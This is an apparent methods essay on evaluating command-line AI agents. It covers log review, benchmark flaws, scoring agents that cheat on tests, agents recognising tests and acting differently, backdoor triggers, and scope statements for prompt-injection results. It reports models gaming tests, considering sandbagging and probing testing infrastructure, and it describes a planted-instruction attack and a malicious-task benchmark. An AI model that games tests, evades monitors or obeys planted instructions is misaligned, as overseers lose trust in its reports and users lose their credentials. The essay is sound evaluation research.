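How to count refusals depends on the claim. The company needs finished repairs, so to the company a refusal is a failure. Someone who wants to know how often A succeeds when it tries can leave out the four refusals, which gives 34 of 48, or 71%. Publishing the whole table lets readers make either calculation. In a comparison of two agents, the tester should remove the same broken tasks for both. Whoever reads the transcripts should sort them without knowing which agent produced them, as far as the logs allow.

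### The second reader

A second person should sort the same transcripts without seeing the first person's labels. If the second person thinks that two of the eight "broken" tasks were sound and that A failed them, the pass rate would be 34 of 54, or 63%. If the two can't agree, the report can give both figures.

Readers of the logs are likely to disagree about agents that give up. Dubois and colleagues class it as an indirect refusal when an agent abandons a task and claims that it can't be solved. But an agent might write the same thing because it has tried everything it knows and lacks the ability to solve the task.

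Language models can do much of the reading in large tests. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes giving several models the transcript and the intended solution, starting with broad criteria that flag too much. People then check the flagged cases and tighten the criteria. Dubois and colleagues say people should also check some of the unflagged transcripts to find out what the models missed.

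How reliable model reviewers are depends on what they are looking for. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals in 400 transcripts. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the reviewer flags, and a perfect score is 1.) One researcher supplied the correct labels, and the paper doesn't make clear which of two models did the reviewing. Judging whether an agent acted safely seems much harder. In tests that UK AISI describes, model judges disagreed with human annotators about 23% of the time for one model and 28% for another, and were usually more lenient.

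### What the logs of a customer service benchmark revealed

Kirgis and colleagues argue for log review in general. They closely read hundreds of logs from prominent agent benchmarks and leaderboards, grouped the problems they found, and compared them with reports from testing organisations such as METR and UK AISI.

The threats to internal validity they describe can raise or lower scores. Scores are too high when agents look up answers, find shortcuts or tamper with the scoring code, and too low when tools are missing, instructions conflict, the scoring is too strict, or the model refuses or deliberately underperforms. In many of the evaluations they cite, errors in using tools account for at least half of failed tasks. Installing missing Python packages raised performance on one hacking benchmark by 10%, and overly strict scoring led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on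 another.

They also list four threats to external validity that logs can help to expose:

- **Brittle results.** A small change to the prompt, harness or token budget can change the score a great deal. In one study of hacking agents, scores kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million.
- **Bottlenecks in deployment.** One recurring obstacle, such as a pop-up that the agent can't close, can make it useless for a job even while its average score improves.
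- **Hidden progress.** An agent may get further through a hard task than its predecessor did and still score zero.
- **Unmeasured quality.** Code may pass the tests but be hard to read or maintain.

Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the share of tasks that a model passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

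The two averages imply that the models passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks on all five attempts, so removing those tasks was bound to nearly double the score. The search would have missed tasks whose checks accept wrong answers, because Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that almost every model failed, and their instructions to the model reviewers excluded any trial that had passed. The 40.0% may therefore be too high. The evidence that the original score was far too low is still strong, because the researchers checked every task by hand and a team at Amazon independently flagged 20 of the same 25.

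That team flagged 24 tasks in all, and the two human reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had flagged. Removing all 35 would have discarded 12 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound.

Kirgis and colleagues defend using language models to review logs against the objections that this brings back the problems of agent evaluation and uses money that could pay for more trials. They argue that reading a transcript for one behaviour is easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than running extra trials. The τ-Bench figures support the second point, since extra trials would not have repaired the answer keys. But the same figures show that model reviewers should only propose corrections, for people to confirm.

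### Deciding what counts as cheating

Testers often call it cheating when an agent passes a task in a way its designers did not intend. CAISI searched its older logs and found that successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. Of 498 SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests, and o3 passed two by reading a newer version of the software. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, agents often tried to guess the answers to hacking exercises but never succeeded.

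More recently, UK AISI found that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 trials each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or the rules ban it, and the agent takes it as a shortcut to the goal. These rates include failed attempts, whereas CAISI's low counts include only successes, so the difference doesn't show that cheating has increased. UK AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

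A failed attempt to get around a test doesn't change the pass rate, but it matters for a safety claim. When a configuration error made one task unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's testing infrastructure. NIST mentions an experiment that created unsolvable tasks on purpose. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated on them in a majority of cases. Testers can add a few impossible tasks to any test. A pass on one of these tasks must come from a shortcut or a faulty check.

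Evaluators can fairly say that an agent broke the rules only if the rules were clear. CAISI used to tell agents in one hacking benchmark not to look up any further details of a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the target's source code legitimate. The new rule allows the source code and bans published analyses and attack code. In a UK AISI test that OpenAI describes, the instructions named the systems out of scope but didn't explain how agents could use the open internet. UK AISI thinks this omission may have caused two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol.

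Even with agreed labels, the scoring rule can decide the finding. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The result depends on how one counts those trials:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
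|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the trial | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR had earlier estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Which of the two models has the higher estimate therefore depends on the scoring rule.

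Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the trial didn't test. Counting it as success treats exploiting a faulty test as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the trials with cheating assumes that the model would otherwise have done about as well as it did on similar tasks, but it may cheat mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

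A company that wants working repairs should count shortcuts as failures. A tester who wants to know the most a model could do should report the results under all three rules, as METR did. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

### What an outside tester cannot settle

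Reading every transcript still leaves some questions open, because the provider's servers hold part of the evidence.

| Question | What the tester can record | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model or the provider's filter refuse? | The wording, and any policy flag in the response | The same requests with the filter off |
| Did another model answer? | The model name that the provider reports | The provider's server logs |
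| What did the unshown reasoning contain? | A summary, or only a token count | The raw reasoning |
| Did the agent behave differently because it recognised a test? | Remarks about testing, and differences between versions of the test | Logs from real use, and access to the model's internal activity |

In UK AISI's hacking exercises, 31% of one model's transcripts contained a flag from the provider's usage policy, and 10% contained a standard refusal. The institute could count the two separately because the flags were visible. If a provider returns only an apology, a tester can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it. The institute can arrange tests with some safety filters disabled, as its *Incident Report* explains, but ordinary customers can't.

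The reasoning matters because two agents can take the same actions for different reasons. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test and then answered honestly, so an outside tester would have seen only the honest answer.

### When the agent may recognise the test

In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) compare AI agents to malware, which often checks whether it is running on a security analyst's machine and behaves harmlessly if it is. They don't claim that agents are malicious. Their concern applies to any system that can detect a test and, for whatever reason, behaves differently when it does.

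The evidence is preliminary. In openly available models, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity can separate test prompts from real ones, and they appear to do this better in larger models. This shows that the network carries information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the model acts on it. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appears, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. Such behaviour is therefore possible, but these experiments don't measure how common it is in commercial agents.

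Evidence on whether recent commercial models recognise tests is mixed. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Nexairi Mentis, a secondary source, reports that the models in an April 2026 UK AISI study did not reliably distinguish realistic test scenarios from deployment. Nobody has shown how much recognising a test changes the results of ordinary command-line tests, so a tester should neither ignore the possibility nor use it to dismiss every good result.

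Command-line agents have many chances to notice that they are being tested, because they can list files, running programs and network connections. Dubois and colleagues mention a benchmark whose error messages revealed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", a flaw found only later. Testers should search the test environment for such clues before the first trial.

Aonzo and colleagues recommend listing everything the agent can observe and what it might gain by behaving differently. They also advise running the same tasks in several versions of the harness, with different tools, logging and delays, and reporting the worst result. This is sensible, but the worst of several noisy results is usually worse than the agent's true performance. If an agent's true attack success rate is 20% in each of five versions, with 60 independent trials per version, the highest measured rate will average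 about 26%. The tester should publish all five rates and repeat the worst version before drawing a conclusion from it.

They also suggest shadow execution, in which the agent works with realistic services while the tester blocks irreversible actions. In the invented test, agent A could work in a copy of the company's repository with a publishing key that looks real but has no effect. The tester would then compare the agent's actions there with its actions in the standard test. Similar behaviour in both is reassuring, though the agent could still have recognised both as tests from a clue they share.

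Aonzo and colleagues also propose treating repeated checks of the environment as a warning sign, limiting what the agent can learn from them, and repeating security tests at unpredictable times after deployment. Agents also make such checks during ordinary programming, because they often need to find out which software is installed, so a count of the checks means little without a comparison from normal work.

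Logs from everyday use avoid the problem of an agent recognising a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searches 8,600 real transcripts for misbehaviour, partly for this reason. But researchers can't choose the tasks or plant the same attack in each one, so such logs complement controlled tests but can't replace them.

### The case for deeper access

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model that METR calls "railfree", and information about incidents inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to internal systems,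 which traditional testing before release doesn't provide. A black-box tester has even less access than METR had, so can't rule it out from a clean set of logs.

Deeper access can also reduce a tester's independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. It therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A tester who buys the product and signs no such agreement is usually freer to publish.

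If a company wants to know how often agent A, with its filters and default permissions in place, will refuse a legitimate repair or leak a password file, a black-box test with carefully read logs is still the better evidence. Seeing the model's raw reasoning would mainly help explain those failures. Supporting a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or isn't hiding its behaviour requires deeper access, and even then the evidence may be inconclusive.

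## Writing the scope statement

Once the tester has read the logs, the report can give a corrected score, a margin of error and the questions that black-box access left unanswered. Readers will still apply the score to their own agents unless the authors state its limits in a scope statement, which lists the systems, settings and attackers the result covers and the evidence for that coverage.

### A template

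The template has twelve fields, and each one guards against a particular misreading.

| Field | What to write | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | The provider's exact model identifier, the harness and its version, and whether any other model answered | The result holds for every version sold under the same name |
| Dates | The first and last trial, and the latest routine check | The score describes the agent as it is today |
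| Settings and permissions | Reasoning effort, limits on tokens, steps and time, the permission mode, and who approved what | "Default settings" meant the same to the tester as to the reader |
| Tasks | Their source, number and version, and how the tester chose them | The pass rate predicts success on the reader's own work |
| Environment | The machine, network routes, credentials within reach, and which services were real | The agent resisted an attack that its surroundings blocked |
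| Attacker | Goal, access, knowledge, feedback, attempts, skill and budget | A low rate also holds against someone who can watch and try again |
| Trials and exclusions | Tasks, runs per task, and what happened to crashes, refusals and faulty tasks | Many reruns of a few tasks amount to a large sample |
| Uncertainty | The interval and how the tester calculated it | A small lead or a zero is a settled fact |
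| Varied and fixed | What differed between the trials, and what stayed the same | The model caused a difference that came from the harness |
| Covered | The systems, work and attackers the claim is about, and why the sample represents them | The result applies to all agents, or to nothing beyond these trials |
| Not covered | The nearest cases that readers will ask about | Silence means "probably the same" |
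| What would overturn it | A result that would make the authors withdraw or change the claim | Any later failure refutes the claim, or none can |

Testers should fill in every field, because readers can't tell whether a blank means "none" or that the testers forgot to fill it in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires authors to list the tools and scaffolding they gave the model or to state that they gave none. Testers can also write "unknown", for example when the provider doesn't reveal whether a filter was active.

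The permissions and environment fields need the most detail for a command-line agent. Bin and colleagues ask for the sandbox policy, the approvals, the measures against destructive actions and any effects outside the test. Network routes are especially important because 19 of the 22 incidents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) involved unrestricted outgoing connections.

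A useful entry in the "not covered" field names the cases readers are most likely to have in mind, such as the next version, a looser permission mode or a private repository. "Results may not generalise" is a poor entry because it is true of every study.

For the invented test of agent A, suppose that the tester used the same instruction in all 60 contributor guides and also ran each task without it. The completed statement could read:

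> Between 2 and 6 June 2026 we tested agent A, version 3.1, in its default mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions. Every response named the same model. The agent repaired 60 failing tests in small public Python projects, on a 32 GB machine with open internet access and a file of dummy passwords. One security engineer spent two days writing an instruction, using only the product's public documentation, and never saw the agent's responses. We placed this instruction in each project's contributor guide. The agent sent the file in 12 of 60 trials (20%, 95% interval 12% to 32%). It never sent the file in 60 further trials without the instruction. We changed nothing else between the two sets, ran each task once in each set and excluded no trials. We claim this rate only for version 3.1 in this mode, for similar repairs to similar projects, and for this instruction. The rate in our private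 Java repositories could be higher or lower. We give no estimate for other versions or permission modes, for servers without internet access, or for attackers who revise their text. We would withdraw the claim if the provider's records showed that another model had answered. We would revise the rate if a repeat on 60 new tasks of the same kind gave 3 successes or fewer, or 24 or more.

An exact test at the 5% level would distinguish either of those repeat results from 12 of 60. But a repeat with 15 successes would agree with the original test, even though someone might report it as "a 25% increase".

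### A model from psychology

The fields on coverage and on what would overturn the claim follow the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), who recommended in *Constraints on Generality* that every empirical paper identify the populations its findings apply to and justify that choice. They meant populations of materials and procedures as well as people. If a study shows undergraduates invented headlines, its authors should say whether they expect the same result with older adults or real headlines, and why.

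A scope statement helps later researchers interpret their own results. A careful repeat that fails inside the stated population counts against the original finding, while one that fails outside it shows where the finding stops holding. Without the statement, the original authors can dismiss any failed repeat by pointing to a difference in conditions.

Authors may also claim more than they tested if they give a reason. The tester of agent A could write, "We expect the same rate in version 3.1.1, because its release notes list only changes to the display." Readers can see that this is a prediction rather than a result, and someone can check it.

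### What existing standards ask for

Organisations and research groups have published several sets of reporting rules for AI tests, but none of those compared here covers all twelve fields. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents on automated benchmarks. NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March.

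The July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the draft. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide is for outside testers who run ready-made automated evaluations. It recommends that they define precisely what they are measuring, name the aspects they leave out and document each change to the protocol. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but it excludes agent tests, red teaming and the interpretation of results from its scope and refers readers to other guides for agents.

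One of those guides, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), contains the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or choose benchmarks. The checklist covers whether solving a task requires the skill in question, whether passing the task's check means that the agent solved it, and how the benchmark's results are reported. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven, faulty scoring in seven and incomplete reporting in all ten. On τ-bench Airline, which Kirgis and colleagues later corrected, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, because some tasks were deliberately impossible and doing nothing counted as the right answer.

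Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) use software instead of a form in *Evaluation Cards*. Their system collects published results, puts them in a common format, shows readers what is missing and traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to one subset of a benchmark called MATH-500.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for studies that test a named language model on practical work. Under one item, authors state whether their claim is about the best models available, the models people actually use or one price tier. A study of GPT-5.4 mini would pass this item if it claimed to describe a deployed model, but not if it claimed to describe the frontier. The last item covers whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

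*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) sets out a six-part minimum standard, the only list in this group written for agents that act on outside systems. Zhu and Cai want reports to separate what the agent attempted, what it technically completed, what it completed within the rules, and what someone verified from outside. If agent A repairs a fault by editing a file that its instructions put off limits, it has technically completed the task but broken the rules, and a single pass rate would hide the violation.

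| Standard | Purpose | What it asks for | Status | Gap for tests of command-line agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Good practice in automated benchmark tests | Practices for setting objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting results | Draft of January 2026, voluntary | An adaptive attack search is a different kind of test |
| Best practice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Helping outside testers run existing evaluations | Objective, definition of what is measured, excluded aspects, changes to the protocol | Published July 2026 | Leaves out agent tests, red teaming and interpretation |
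| Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues | Building and assessing agent benchmarks | Sound tasks, sound scoring, open reporting | Published 2025, applied to ten benchmarks | Assesses the benchmark, not one agent's configuration |
| Evaluation Cards by Reuel and colleagues | Making published results comparable | Items from design to publication, any of which may stay empty | In operation, with results for 5,816 models | Its reproducibility check looks at prompting and generation settings, not permissions |
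| VERSIO-AI by Gringras and Salahshoor | Studies of a named model on practical work | Model identifier, dates, reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding, runs, match between conclusion and evidence | Candidate version 1.2, open to comment | No item for permissions, environment or attacker |
| Six-part standard by Zhu and Cai | Agents that act on outside systems | Model, harness, environment, separated outcomes, repeated trials and costs, archived traces | Proposal in a review article | No field for the systems the claim covers |
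| Constraints on generality | Empirical papers in psychology | Target populations, with reasons | Proposed in 2017 | No fields for versions, settings or attackers |

Zhu and Cai's list is the best starting point for describing a command-line agent's configuration. For security claims, they also ask for the permissions, the exact boundary between what the system trusts and what it doesn't, and task performance alongside attack outcomes. VERSIO-AI and the psychologists' proposal give better guidance on the claim itself, which most of the other standards barely cover.

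Gringras and Salahshoor haven't settled which VERSIO-AI items should be compulsory. In their paper, they propose that journals reject studies that omit the model version, the kind of claim or the reasoning mode. The separate specification instead lists the model version and the test date as compulsory, a mismatch they acknowledge. For agents, the test date should be compulsory so that readers can look up what the vendor has changed since.

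### How papers report in practice

Gringras and Salahshoor designed VERSIO-AI in response to their audit of the research literature. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model sorted the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on practical work such as medicine, law, education or programming.

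For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the strongest model tested with the strongest one available at the time. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, or ten months of progress at the rate the best score was rising. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this index by roughly three-quarters of that amount.

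The size of this gap depends heavily on the assumed test date. Most papers don't say when the tests took place, so the audit assumed 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 with a delay of a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score, the median was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. That figure could be too low for the other papers, because authors who record the date may also take more care over which model they test. The direction of the gap is much more certain than its size, because the median stayed above zero under every assumption about the delay.

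The audit also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor labelled a sample of papers themselves to correct the errors of the language model that read the abstracts. The estimate would be 50.2% using only one person's labels and 58.6% using only the other's. Among the labelled papers, the share rose from 42.4% for those published up to 2024 to 59.9% for those from 2025 and 2026. Not all of these conclusions are overstatements, because the audit counts a general conclusion the same way whether the study tested many leading models or one weak model.

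The papers also left out many of the details needed to correct an overstatement. Of the 4,757 papers available to the audit in full text, 18.4% gave a test date. Among those on programming, only 5% did. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to tools. Only 1.2% reported every setting that applied to their model.

These figures mostly describe tests of chatbots in medicine and other fields. The search probably missed about 40% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas the researchers checked. The audit doesn't show that any conclusion was wrong, because nobody reran the studies with better models.

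*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* counts what 102 agent evaluations leave out. Ninety don't report whether the agent knew its budget. Seventy-nine don't separate running out of budget from ordinary failure, and 58 have no separate category for an agent that stopped safely or asked for help. Only 23 distinguish an attempt to act outside the permitted scope from an action outside it that had an effect.

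Company reports are no better at giving the settings needed to repeat a test. Reuel and colleagues' system holds about 102,000 published results, and 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same kind of result, the outside party supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developer none, though some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the system doesn't cover. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a model's score on a benchmark. Where several organisations had reported scores on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

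### Four sentences and their corrections

Overstatement often comes from a single missing phrase, so authors can usually correct it without rewriting the report. The examples below use the invented test of agents A and B.

| Place | Overstated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Command-line agents leak their users' passwords | One planted instruction made agent A 3.1 send out a password file in 12 of 60 repair tasks |
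| Abstract | Prompt injection works against coding agents one time in five. | In June 2026, one fixed instruction made agent A 3.1, in its default mode, send out a dummy password file in 12 of 60 repairs to small public projects (95% interval 12% to 32%). We did not test other agents, or attackers who revise their text. |
| Comparison | Agent A is safer than agent B. | On the same 60 tasks, the instruction worked only on A in 2 and only on B in 11 (exact p = 0.02). Each agent ran in its own harness and default mode, so we cannot say whether the model or the harness made the difference. |
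| Null result | The update makes agent A immune to planted instructions. | The updated agent A sent the file in none of 60 trials with the same instruction (one-sided 95% upper limit 4.9%). The old version, which we tested in the same week, sent it in 11. We did not try new instructions. |

The corrected title is longer but more interesting, because it describes something that happened. A shorter title, "A planted instruction can make agent A leak a password file", is also accurate, since one reproduced failure is enough to support "can". A title can't include every condition, but it can name the agent instead of referring to "agents".

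Calling agent A "safer" in the comparison is wrong, even though the difference is statistically significant, because the test covered only one instruction and agent A might do worse with another. The comparison should also give each agent's pass rate on the repairs.

The correction to the null result uses the old version as the positive control. The word "immune" would still be wrong after 6,000 clean trials, because they would all test the same instruction.

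The abstract of *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) shows how to report a result that found no improvement. The paper tested an addition to the author's own harness on 12 Terminal-Bench tasks. The agent passed 17 of 36 trials both with and without the addition, and used about 50% more output tokens with it. Creadore reports these numbers in the abstract and concludes that the pilot "does not support superiority". That claim is as strong as it should be for so small a test, because treating the trials as independent gives a 95% margin of about 23 percentage points on the difference, so the addition could still help or harm considerably. The abstract also states that the evidence does not establish security against attackers or safety in production, so readers don't have to infer this from the methods.

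### Why limits belong beside the claim

Many readers never reach a limitations section because it comes near the end of a report, and some can't access the full text at all. The audit in *Frontier Lag* could retrieve machine-readable full text for only a quarter of its papers, partly because of paywalls, which also block clinicians and civil servants without a subscription. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of the full texts specified whether it was on, but only 2.2% of the abstracts did. Most authors who recorded this setting probably left it out of the abstract.

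The audit's abstract gives both the headline figure of 10.45 points and the median gap for papers with a stated test date, 3.52 points. Its conclusion gives only the 10.45 and leaves out the assumed dates behind it. The limitations section explains the difference, but someone who quotes the conclusion will pass on the larger number without that assumption.

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that general claims in abstracts spread into news stories, purchasing decisions and policy papers. This is plausible, but they didn't trace any chain of citations, so we can't tell from their audit how often it happens or how much harm it does.

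One way to choose which limits to state in the abstract is to ask whether a reader who didn't know about them would act differently. Leaving out the permission mode could lead a company to install agent A in a looser mode, so the mode belongs in the sentence that gives the 20%. The machine's memory probably had little effect on whether the agent sent the file, so it can go in the methods. The limitations section can then cover matters that need explaining, such as why the tester couldn't use private code and which way this might bias the result.

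The same rule applies to charts and tables, because people copy them into slides without the surrounding text. A bar's label should be "Agent A 3.1, default mode, one attempt" rather than "Agent A".

### Do checklists become ritual?

Reuel and colleagues object that forms and checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work developers have already done for other documents, and have not been widely used. Their cards therefore draw on existing records, and evaluators can leave fields empty. Authors may also fill in only the easy fields and consider the job done. *Frontier Lag* found that the papers it audited consistently reported the temperature setting but rarely mentioned tools or scaffolding, which can affect an agent's score far more. Even a completed field doesn't guarantee quality, since authors may fully describe a bad prompt.

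The objection is strongest against long forms that nobody checks. Twelve fields are manageable if software fills in most of them. The testing framework can export the model identifier, versions, dates, limits and trial counts from its logs, so the tester writes only the fields that need judgement. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three compulsory items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences.

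People can also find real faults when they use checklists to investigate. Zhu and colleagues applied theirs to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of cyberattack tasks, while it was still in development, and the corrections removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. This was one benchmark, reviewed by the people who wrote the checklist, so it doesn't show that a mandatory form would help ordinary authors. A simple safeguard is to have a colleague compare the scope statement with the title and abstract. If the statement covers one agent and the title covers all of them, the authors have filled in the form without limiting their claims, and the colleague can point this out before publication.

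### Does disclosure help attackers?

Attackers could in principle learn from a scope statement which version and permission mode is weak, where to plant an instruction and how often it works. Zhu and Cai recognise this tension when they make archiving traces subject to privacy and security constraints.

Most of what an attacker needs, however, isn't in the template. Readers can judge how far a result generalises without seeing the instruction's wording, if they know that it was in a contributor guide, that the attacker had one attempt and that it worked 12 times in 60. The tester can give the wording and full logs to the vendor and to researchers who agree to keep them private, and publish the scope statement with a note of what it leaves out. Creadore's public files similarly omit credentials, customer data and private prompts, and the paper states that this limits how much others can reproduce.

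The exact version is more sensitive while the weakness is unfixed, but customers need it to tell whether their own installation is affected. The usual practice in computer security is to tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. If the authors have to publish earlier, they can withhold the version, say that they have done so and add it later. Leaving it out permanently would harm customers more than attackers, who can test the current version themselves.

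Withholding attack texts prevents other laboratories from rerunning the test. The result deserves less confidence until somebody with access to the texts has repeated it, and the scope statement should record whether anyone has.

### Are narrow claims any use to decision makers?

Regulators can't wait for a test of every agent in every company, so they ask how far results generalise. According to the International Network's guide, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, and a developer can't do that without saying which settings the result should extend to. A scope statement therefore helps to answer regulators' question, even if one like "version 3.1, in June, on 60 small projects" may sound like a refusal to answer it.

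Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, show how narrow studies can still inform policy. They graded 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the right property, covered all of it and would hold outside the laboratory. No study was rated high on this last criterion, external validity. They therefore called the overall risk "weakly plausible", which in their scheme means that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, and isn't an estimate of probability. They advise governments to pay for more realistic tests, and not to dismiss the risk or treat it as an emergency.

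A graded label like this is more useful to a minister than the claim "AI agents are dangerous" or a list of 19 narrow findings. But the label depends on judgement. For a system's awareness of its own situation, it ranges from "weakly plausible" to "highly implausible" depending on how strictly graders score the studies. Decision makers therefore need the reasons along with the label, and graders can only give reasons if the original studies state their scope.

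Narrow claims can support firm decisions about situations close to those tested. The company that tested agent A knows that an ordinary text file made the agent send out passwords in about a fifth of the trials. That is enough reason to keep the real publishing key off any machine where agent A reads files from strangers, whatever the exact rate in the company's Java repositories. The 60 clean trials with one instruction are not enough to justify approving the updated version. The evidence needed depends on the decision, and one reproduced failure can justify a simple precaution. To decide whether to allow such agents at all, the company's managers will have to use their judgement as well as the test results. They should record that judgement as their own, with their reasons, so that nobody later cites it as a test result.

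## Worked example: restating the results of a published security test

*Your Cursor is Not Secure* introduces AdvCLI, a benchmark of 140 malicious tasks for command-line agents. In the August 2026 revision, the researchers ran it on seven agents and products built on nine models. The attacker is the user, who openly asks the agent to do harm. The results therefore don't show how an agent would react to an instruction planted in a file, as in the invented test of agent A.

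### How the test works

The tasks run on three Linux hosts in an isolated network: a workstation, an administration server and a web server. The hosts have made-up credentials and some deliberately weak settings. Three experts from the researchers' institution built the tasks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. They kept a task only if it ran entirely inside the sandbox and a fixed script could check its outcome.

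Forty tasks are direct requests that name a harmful goal. Another 74 also describe a technique for reaching the goal, and the remaining 26 are multi-stage attacks.

Scripts check the machines directly rather than using a language model to judge the results. If the agent was asked to delete a folder, a script checks from a separate session whether the folder is gone. If the agent was supposed to plant something that acts later, another script creates the condition that triggers it before checking the result.

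The researchers report the attack success rate and a start rate (their "BSR"), which is the share of tasks that the agent does not immediately refuse. The main results come from one attempt at each task.

### One model in two harnesses

Four of the models ran in both ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The table converts the percentages for the 26 multi-stage tasks into counts.

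| Model | Started in ReAct | Completed in ReAct | Started in OpenClaw | Completed in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 1 | 23 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 6 | 1 | 22 | 6 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 3.85% of these tasks in ReAct and 57.69% in OpenClaw. With so few tasks, Wilson's formula is a good way to calculate the margin of error, because it also works for rates near zero. For an observed rate p on n tasks, the 95% interval is

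[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives about 0.7% to 19% for ReAct and 39% to 74% for OpenClaw. Both harnesses ran the same tasks, so a paired test is possible even without the task-by-task results. If OpenClaw also completed the one task that ReAct completed, then OpenClaw alone completed 14 tasks and ReAct alone completed none. If it didn't, those counts are 15 and 1. The exact sign test gives p < 0.001 in both cases.

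The researchers also gave DeepSeek five attempts at each task in ReAct, and it still completed only one of the 26, so bad luck on the first run probably doesn't explain the low ReAct score. They didn't publish a five-attempt result for OpenClaw.

Results for the other three models don't support a general claim that OpenClaw is more dangerous. Kimi K2.6 went from one completed task to seven, which gives a p-value of 0.03 or 0.07, depending on whether the seven include the original one. The changes for GLM 5.1 and GPT-4o could be due to chance, and GPT-4o's went in the opposite direction.

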